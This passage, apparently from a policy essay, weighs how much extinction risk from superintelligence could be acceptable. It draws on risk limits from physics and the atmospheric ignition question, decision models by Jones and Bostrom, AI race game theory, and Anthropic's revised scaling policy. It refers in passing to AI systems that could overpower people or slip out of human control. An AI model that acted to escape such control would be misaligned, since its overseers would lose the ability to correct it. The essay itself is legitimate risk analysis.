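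Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, applied this measure to a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State, which some people feared could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would set off a reaction consuming the Earth. One group of physicists used astronomical evidence to calculate that the chance of this over the collider's ten-year life was at most 1 in 50 million, and called the collider safe. Kent, also a physicist, pointed out that with 6 billion people alive, this limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths. Nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population. Kent replied that sensible policy is averse to risk, so a small chance of killing everyone is at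 least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number.

He then worked out what limit would be consistent with British rules on nuclear waste. Those rules required operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident likely to kill about five people until it was below one in a million per year. Extinction would kill about a billion times as many people, so the limit should be about a billion times lower, or 10<sup>−15</sup> a year.

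This still counts only people who are already alive. If a disaster killed 99% of them, 82 million would survive and could rebuild. Killing the last 1% as well would hardly change the number of deaths, but it would prevent every later generation from existing. Kent supposes that 10 billion people could live on Earth at a time, for 100 years each, over the next billion years. That makes 10<sup>17</sup> lives, and including them lowers his limit to 10<sup>−22</sup> a year. Anyone who thinks never existing harms nobody will reject this step, and Kent concedes it is hard to say whose loss it would be.

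Nobody could show that a project met either of these limits. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued, the chance of a mistake in a safety argument is far larger than 10<sup>−15</sup>. A regulator who took the number literally might have to forbid anything with a conceivable route to extinction. Kent considers the objection that such strict rules would make progress impossible. He answers that physicists could have lowered the bounds on the collider's risk a great deal if they had tried, and that people could reconsider the policy if it proved unworkable. The numbers are probably more useful for comparison. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction sounds tiny, but it is enormous by the standards people already apply to nuclear waste.

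### Limits for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly set limits on what a model can do. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, but they could define the thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of its risk.

Koessler and colleagues would use a risk limit to choose the capability limit. Suppose a regulator decides that no model may raise the chance of terrorists acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points. Analysts would identify the ways a model could help terrorists and estimate how capable it would have to be to exceed the risk limit. Developers would then test for that level of capability, which they can measure far better than they can measure the risk.

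Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk its new model poses is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate of that risk, and nobody can yet check these estimates reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to define the limits.

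Many developers also count only marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they don't all use the same baseline. Counting only marginal risk could hide a large total. If 20 models in a row each add 0.05 percentage points to the risk left by the one before, every release seems harmless, but together they raise the risk by one percentage point.

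### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The nearest precedent comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to ignite the surrounding air and burn the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the project's scientific head, took a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who ran its plutonium work. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942, while Philip Ball's Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts it a year later.

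A bomb could ignite the atmosphere only if fusion heated the air faster than the air cooled. Hot air loses energy as X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the first bomb would not make the air hot or dense enough to ignite. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a detailed calculation in 1946, the year after the first test. Where they were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in one version they assumed that every collision caused a reaction. Even then, they calculated that the air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, which they found disquieting. At around 100 billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but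 a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees.

The three authors admitted a remote chance that the air could burn in some way they hadn't modelled, and they recommended more work. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found it even less likely than the report had assumed. Bethe's argument relied less on the details. In a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020, he compared the air around a bomb with the inside of a star. Fusion happens more often in the star, yet the sun would still take millions of years to use up its carbon.

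Compton's limit comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage, in which Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that "calculation proved the figures slightly less". With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Several times that many people died on an average day of the Second World War.

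Probably no one ever used the figure. The 1946 report contains no probability, and Bethe later wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Ball notes that many of Compton's remarks in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so we can't be sure how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton never corrected an account that made him look reckless. Retellings have also changed the number. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, which is nine times lower.

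The figure most likely did not come from a calculation, even if Compton did name it as the most he would accept. It also conflicts with another remark in Buck's article, that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, that remark rules out accepting any chance of ending humanity above zero.

The scientists seem to have settled the question among themselves. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote that he found no evidence that they told civilian leaders about it. Few members of the public heard of the danger until Buck's article came out, 14 years after the first test.

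Their decision was easier to defend than a decision to build superintelligence would be, because they could start from well-understood physics, exaggerate every danger and still find that the fire would go out. AI developers have no comparable theory of what goals a trained network will have. In 2025 Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence, but at present that estimate would have no firmer basis than Compton's own figure.

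### Taking a risk and imposing one

A climber on a dangerous mountain risks their own life, while a factory owner who pollutes a town's air to save money imposes a risk on the residents. A city that lets ambulances break the speed limit also imposes a risk on pedestrians, but those pedestrians may need an ambulance one day.

People tolerate much more risk when they choose it. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that the public accepts voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. Consent can also justify a risk that would otherwise be too high, as when a patient agrees to a dangerous operation.

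Defenders of superintelligence can compare it to the ambulance, since they expect nearly everyone to benefit. They can add that the developers would die along with everyone else if it went wrong. That is some evidence that the developers are sincere, but sharing a risk doesn't give them permission to impose it on others, just as a drunk driver may not endanger other people because he is also in danger.

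The benefits might also be shared very unevenly. A 70-year-old with cancer might accept a 2% chance of human extinction for a good chance of a cure. That trade is much worse for a healthy ten-year-old. Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, and nobody can ask them whether they accept the risk.

Requiring everyone's consent would let any one of 8.2 billion people veto building superintelligent AI. The same rule would stop cities from running ambulances, which endanger other road users. Governments usually accept such risks on behalf of citizens, who can vote them out. But Americans are only about 4% of humanity, so even a unanimous vote in Congress would impose the risk on the other 96%. No legislature has voted to accept that risk. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, quoted in Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, said that power is already so concentrated that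 people don't have the option of collectively rejecting AGI.

### Must builders prove safety first?

If nobody can obtain everyone's consent, the public could at least apply the precautionary principle, as Hunt and Yampolskiy want, and require builders to show first that a system is safe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell supports a moderate form of this principle. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release for the Statement on Superintelligence, Hardin (2026) quotes him as asking only for "adequate safety measures" on a technology that its own developers say could cause extinction.

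Opponents reply that no major technology has ever met such a standard. The Wright brothers could not have proved that flying was safe. This is a good objection to demanding proof of safety, but not to demanding evidence of it. Drug companies must run trials before they sell a medicine, and manufacturers must satisfy a regulator before a new airliner carries passengers. Many of these rules came only after fatal accidents, which would be too late if the accident caused human extinction.

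Opponents say that delay also harms people without their consent, since patients who die waiting for AI-developed medicines never agreed to wait. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a principle which forbids every serious risk forbids both acting and waiting, so it gives no guidance.

A narrower principle avoids this problem by applying only to harms from which humanity could never recover. It gives a reason to be more cautious about extinction than about delay, but it doesn't determine how long a delay would be justified.

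Kent points out that benefits can justify a risk but can't make it negligible. A developer who relies on the benefits should therefore say how large a risk it believes those benefits justify.

Others would accept a new risk if it were smaller than the natural risks people already face. Kent cites an estimate that the Earth has a 1 in 100 million chance each year of being hit by an asteroid 10 km across, which could plausibly wipe out humanity. A 1% yearly risk from AI would be a million times greater.

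### What the polls asked

Polls are the closest thing to evidence of what the public would accept, though these cover only Americans. Some of the sponsors want particular policies. The Future of Life Institute, whose 2025 results Hardin reports, campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute, the think tank behind *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), also commissioned the 2023 poll in Vox. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) report two polls conducted for news organisations. The table paraphrases the questions.

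| Sponsor and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Should regulation aim to actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Should superintelligence wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable? | 64% yes |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters, ±4.2 points | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
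| CBS News and YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 US adults, ±2.5 points | What should happen to the pace of AI development? | More want it slowed; very few want it stopped |
| Associated Press and NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |

The answers depend heavily on the options people are given. In 2023 most people wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence, but in 2026 only a fifth chose a ban when they could have safety standards instead. When the AI Policy Institute offered only a temporary ban or no rules, the ban won by 63% to 17%. These results suggest that most Americans want safeguards and would choose a ban mainly if they couldn't have them. The two news polls, which asked about AI in general rather than superintelligence, also found that people were uneasy about the pace.

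Advocates sometimes claim more than their polls support. Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5% supported the current unregulated development, but the other 95% would include people who were unsure and people who would be happy with a regulated race. The institute also reports that two-thirds of respondents in the same survey thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity", but the question specified AI developed "without proper safeguards". The institute encourages independent researchers to run more such surveys.

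People also want things that may conflict. In the CBS News poll, most respondents thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, yet many also wanted development to slow down.

Most people in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted superintelligence to be safe before anyone builds it, but they may disagree about what counts as safe. One person might accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and another might accept one in a hundred. They would need to know the odds before agreeing to the risk, as a patient does before an operation.

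## The case for accepting the risk

To decide whether to build superintelligence, we also need to consider what will happen if we don't. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that an aligned superintelligence might be able to cure. If it could, each year of delay would also lead to deaths. An economist and a philosopher have tried to work out how large a risk of extinction those benefits could justify.

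### What faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. He also assumes that each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure he calls "completely made up". In his model, society decides how many years to run the AI, then stops and keeps the standard of living it has reached.

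Another year of use is worthwhile if the extra growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. People should therefore stop when

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate, $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so $v$ starts at roughly 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, $g/\delta$ is 10. People should keep going until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

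How long $v$ takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2, satisfaction has a ceiling, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of 4%. If $\gamma$ is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%.

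The yearly risk of 1% is an invented number, and doubling it changes the best choice from 40 years of use to none. At 2%, $g/\delta$ is 5, which is already below 6.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model by Jones, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. He also has the AI cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

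| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When satisfaction has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because that ceiling doesn't limit their value. As Jones puts it, they are "in the same units" as extinction, since both change a person's chance of dying. At his discount rate, halving the death rate makes the future worth a third more. That justifies a risk of up to 25%, because a 75% chance of a future worth 4/3 as much equals the value of the current one. Most of the 29% in the table comes from this 25%.

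Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people disagree. He also leaves out the option of making AI safer before using it. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extended the model to allow a pause. Houlden later corrected an error in his code and found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

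### Surgery instead of roulette

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison with Russian roulette. He thinks building superintelligence is "more like undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because everyone alive today will eventually die without it. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

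Suppose someone has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well she will live another 1,000 years, and if it goes badly she will die at once. Her life expectancy is the same either way when

$$(1-x)\times 1000 = 40$$

so she breaks even at a 96% risk of death. Bostrom uses 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and gets 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to her 40, the limit would be 33%.

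These limits assume that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3% a year, as Bostrom does in some versions, the 97% falls to about 44%. People may also feel that the ninth century of life would add less than the first. Bostrom tries a mild version of this, which lowers the 96% in the simple example only to about 91%. But someone who thought 1,000 years was only twice as good as 40 would break even at a 50% risk.

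The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would accept anything close to these odds. He expects that few would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but it's hard to believe that many would accept 96%. Bostrom himself notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years.

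### The value of waiting

The 96% limit compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait. Suppose a fraction $m$ of people die during a year's delay, and the risk from AI falls from $p$ to $p'$ in that time. If we count only who survives to benefit, waiting is better when

$$(1-m)(1-p') > 1-p$$

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk from AI is 20%, waiting a year pays once it lowers that risk to 19.4%, a cut of about 0.6 percentage points. A year's delay means about 62 million deaths, and a launch today would have an 80% chance of preventing them, so the expected cost is about 50 million lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.6 points saves about the same number. (If we also count the year that people live before the launch, the required cut falls to about 0.5 points.)

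So someone could prefer a 96% risk to never having superintelligence, and still want to postpone it because of a 20% risk.

Bostrom's models often favour shorter waits than this suggests, because they assume that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. He chose that rate because it gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But real deaths are concentrated in old age, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies less than a third of that rate. The table compares his results with those his formula gives for a 0.75% annual death rate.

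| Risk now | Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if 2.5% die each year | Best wait if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | a tenth | none | none |
| 5% | half | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | a hundredth | none | none |
| 20% | a tenth | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |

The 11-year wait is somewhat too long, because today's population would age during it and die at a higher rate. If the death rate had risen to 1% by then, the best wait would be about eight and a half years. The best wait is also shorter if people are impatient for a better life. With a 3% discount rate, and life after a successful launch twice as good as life now, launching at once is best in Bostrom's model when the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Under the same assumptions but with a 0.75% death rate, the best wait is 2.4 years.

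Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, the risk of AGI killing everyone starts at 20%. The best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 10% at the rates of safety progress he assumes.

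He made those rates up for illustration. Researchers could certainly learn things from a finished system that they can't learn from weaker ones. But if the system can overpower people, studying it might be the first critical attempt that Yudkowsky warns about, and a long pause to study it would be dangerous too.

### Would weaker AI be enough?

The benefits of superintelligence justify a risk only to the extent that people couldn't get them more safely. If weaker AI could provide 90% of the extra years in the simple example, people would live about 904 more years without superintelligence, compared with 1,000 if they built it and it went well. The break-even risk would fall from 96% to just under 10%.

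Bostrom agrees that a medical breakthrough from weaker AI could justify a much longer wait. He suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. Fewer people would die during that wait than in ten years at today's death rates. But he doubts that weaker AI would reduce deaths quickly, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then take years to reach everyone. Weaker AI could also make waiting more dangerous, for example by helping people produce biological weapons.

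Clinical trials would delay a superintelligence's medicines too, unless it could predict their effects so well that regulators no longer needed the trials. In Bostrom's models, which leave out this delay, the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds.

AI already helps with protein folding and drug discovery, as Jones points out, so systems weaker than superintelligence could plausibly bring many of the cures people hope for. It is much less certain that they could stop ageing, and nearly all of the 1,000 years depend on stopping it. Nobody has shown that superintelligence could do so either.

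### Who would get the extra years?

An average doesn't show how unevenly people share the benefits. Suppose only a tenth of the population gets the 1,000 years, and everyone else keeps their 40. The average is then 136 years before counting the risk, so accepting the risk raises average life expectancy as long as it is below about 71%. But nine people in ten would face the whole risk and gain nothing. Jones's model also assumes that everybody's consumption rises together.

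Even if everyone gets the treatments, people of different ages should want different launch dates. According to Bostrom, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. If the risk from AI is 20%, she benefits from waiting a year only if the wait cuts that risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points. For an 80-year-old with a 5% yearly chance of dying, the wait would have to cut the AI risk by more than about 4 points.

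Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. Jones similarly finds that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, since extra consumption is worth more to them. Both arguments assume that the benefits would reach these people. A poor country would share the risk from the first day even if it got new medicines decades late.

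### People who don't exist yet

The comparison with surgery fits individuals better than it fits humanity. Every person alive today will die, but humanity could continue for a very long time without superintelligence. Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, and also the wishes of living people who care about them. (He complains, too, that Bostrom never mentions consent.)

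Other critics raised similar points in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. The critic also imagined everyone becoming infertile but living happily until they died. Practically any politician would call that a catastrophe, although it wouldn't harm anyone's health or shorten anyone's life.

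One of Bostrom's defenders replied that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, and cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad. That is some evidence that people don't give future generations enormous weight, but in the model they have none. Bostrom answered that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complex view, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He also says in his paper that he isn't recommending any particular policy, though he concedes that people may well quote it as a case for speed.

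Counting future people strengthens the case for waiting, because a delay of a few years would harm them very little, while extinction would prevent them from existing. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile from this point of view if they made extinction less likely.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, since other dangers might destroy humanity while it waited for the risk to reach zero. If those dangers had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year and the risk from AI was 20%, a year's delay would improve humanity's chances if it cut the risk from AI by more than 0.08 percentage points.

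Jones also tries giving the future much more weight. If $\gamma$ is 2 and AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. However, these figures compare adopting AI immediately with never adopting it. If people could first spend 20 years making it safer, nearly all of those later generations would still live longer.

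### Does delay make AI safer?

Waiting helps only if the risk falls quickly enough. If it is 20% now, it has to fall by about a thirtieth of its value each year for the delay to benefit existing people. Nobody has measured how fast it is really falling. Researchers who believe alignment is solvable can reasonably expect it to fall faster than the required rate, given how much AI now helps with safety research. Someone like Yampolskiy, who thinks control is impossible, would expect little or no progress. But if he is right and the risk is close to 100%, the best choice even under Bostrom's model is never to launch.

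How people bring about the delay matters too. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful companies or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, causing AI to advance explosively once the pause ended. A temporary ban could become permanent, or governments could build an oppressive system to enforce it. He also allows that an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might do some good, such as by attracting money to safety research.

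Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead taking extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any lead is now only a few months, much shorter than the 1.3-year pause in his scenario.

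## Why developers and states go ahead despite the danger

Many developers say they go ahead because, if they stopped, somebody less careful would build the same system anyway.

If four companies' projects each carry an independent 10% risk of killing everyone, the total risk is about 34%. If one company drops out, the total falls only to 27%, so its managers can truthfully say that most of the danger would remain without them. But the other three companies' managers can say the same, and if all four go ahead for that reason, everyone faces a 34% risk that nobody chose. Incentives like these are called *race dynamics*, and they lead competitors to take fewer precautions or delay less than they would if they acted together.

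### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of this idea. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

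A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the hostility between teams. At $e = 0$ it doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it. But in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by $\varepsilon$. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, so $se/\mu = 1/n$ and

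$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With five fully hostile teams and $\mu = 2$, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. No team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

The table applies the paper's formulas to $\mu = 2$.

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
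|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more hostility between them. It is also more likely when teams know how capable they are, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk depends on the strongest team's lead over the next, $\Delta$, and the level of hostility, $e$. If the leader's safety level is above $\Delta/e$, the runner-up has a reason to cut corners and overtake. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a fully hostile rival ($e = 1$) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If the hostility were 0.5, the risk would be 40%.

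In both cases where teams know something about their capabilities, the strongest team always wins. It would also have won if every team had chosen full safety, so cutting precautions doesn't change who wins.

The pattern has exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, adding competitors can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With $\mu = 5$ and hostility $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. The race can also be safer when teams know each other's capability. With two teams, and $\mu$ and $e$ both at 0.5, the risk is 67% if everyone's capability is public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

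### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In this model, a disaster is never worse for a team than victory by a rival it hates. Changing that assumption can change what a rational competitor should do.

Suppose two states each decide whether to race. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. The incentive to race then depends on how much a state gets if it races alone.

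| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if an unsafe win is still a prize | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if an unsafe win harms the winner too | 2 | 1 |

If a lone racer gets 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of the 3 they would get if neither raced. Promising not to race doesn't help, because each state gains by breaking its promise.

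If a lone racer gets only 2, a state's best choice depends on how likely the other state is to hold back. If that probability is $p$, holding back is worth $3p$ on average and racing is worth $2p + (1-p)$, so holding back is at least as good when $p$ is 50% or more. This threshold is sensitive to the payoffs. If a lone racer got 2.9, a state would have to be about 91% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself.

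Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a game of this second type, a *trust dilemma*. In their illustration joint restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and holding back alone 0. With those numbers a state should hold back even if it is only 11% sure that the other will. They defend the low value of winning as follows:

1. States have a reason to race only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent.
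2. A rival that expects this has a reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project is finished.
3. AI would have to improve extremely fast to provide such an advantage, since otherwise rivals would keep up. Fast improvement also leaves the least time to develop methods of control.
4. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.
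5. The belief that makes racing attractive therefore also makes it extremely dangerous.

Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, because rivals could keep up if the project leaked and might attack if it didn't. Attacking a nuclear power would be very dangerous too, but Katzke and Futerman think a rival might gamble that it could keep a cyberattack or conventional strike limited.

This is a good argument against a state racing for military dominance. It applies much less to companies, which can have a reason to race as long as they have customers, even with no hope of a decisive military advantage.

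States also have to believe in the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, with none. A simplified version shows why beliefs matter. Two evenly matched states value victory at 1 and defeat at 0, and a state that races alone always wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A lone racer's expected payoff is $0.85 - 0.15C$, where $C$ is how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good victory is. Racing alone is therefore worse than both states pausing once $C$ is above about 2.3.

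If a government thinks the risk of extinction is 15%, racing makes sense only if it considers extinction less than 2.3 times as bad as winning is good, and hardly anyone would say that. But if it thinks the risk is 1%, the threshold rises to 49. A government can therefore care a great deal about extinction and still race, because it thinks extinction is unlikely.

Their full model also allows one state to be ahead. If the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, a laggard that fears one less may use the opportunity to race. States have more reason to pause if winning brings less of an advantage, or if they aren't sure that anyone can build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", though they think it is growing as more people come to fear losing control. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors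 have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers could also go too far without any rivalry. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider people who care only about the common good but disagree about whether some action would serve it. If any one of them can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few would do little harm, released some, and the rabbits destroyed huge areas of farmland.

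If each of $N$ developers has an independent probability $p$ of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If five developers each have a 20% chance of error, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one errs is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. Real developers read much of the same research, so their mistakes probably overlap, which would lower the figure. If they always erred together, it would be 20%.

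A developer who knows about the curse can correct for it by asking what would probably be true if everyone else had considered the same question and decided against going ahead. In one of the paper's examples, four people each judge a project, and their errors are typically as large as the real differences in value between projects. Each should act only if the project looks at least one standard deviation better than break-even. Most people wouldn't do this calculation, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to a group decision or to the law, even while disagreeing with it.

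The curse probably affects who runs AI companies. People who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build rarely found companies to build it, so founders' confidence that it will be safe is weaker evidence than the same confidence from randomly chosen experts.

One state's misjudgment can also block a good treaty. If five states must all sign for it to take effect, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 67% chance that at least one will reject it.

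*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the advice to conform, and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support it. The objection is fair in general, since plenty of good work began with somebody ignoring their colleagues. It is less convincing about extinction, because history includes only mistakes that humanity survived.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

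In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy under which it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this has not happened yet.

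Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

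The old promise was never unconditional. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. The clause at first covered only an extreme emergency, but the policy's second version let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund describe the 2026 change as reversing the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards for future models and would lower them if rivals didn't match them, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

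In a trust dilemma, a credible promise to hold back if the other side does can give the other side a reason to hold back too. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all relevant competitors can make such an argument and its safeguards fall short of theirs.

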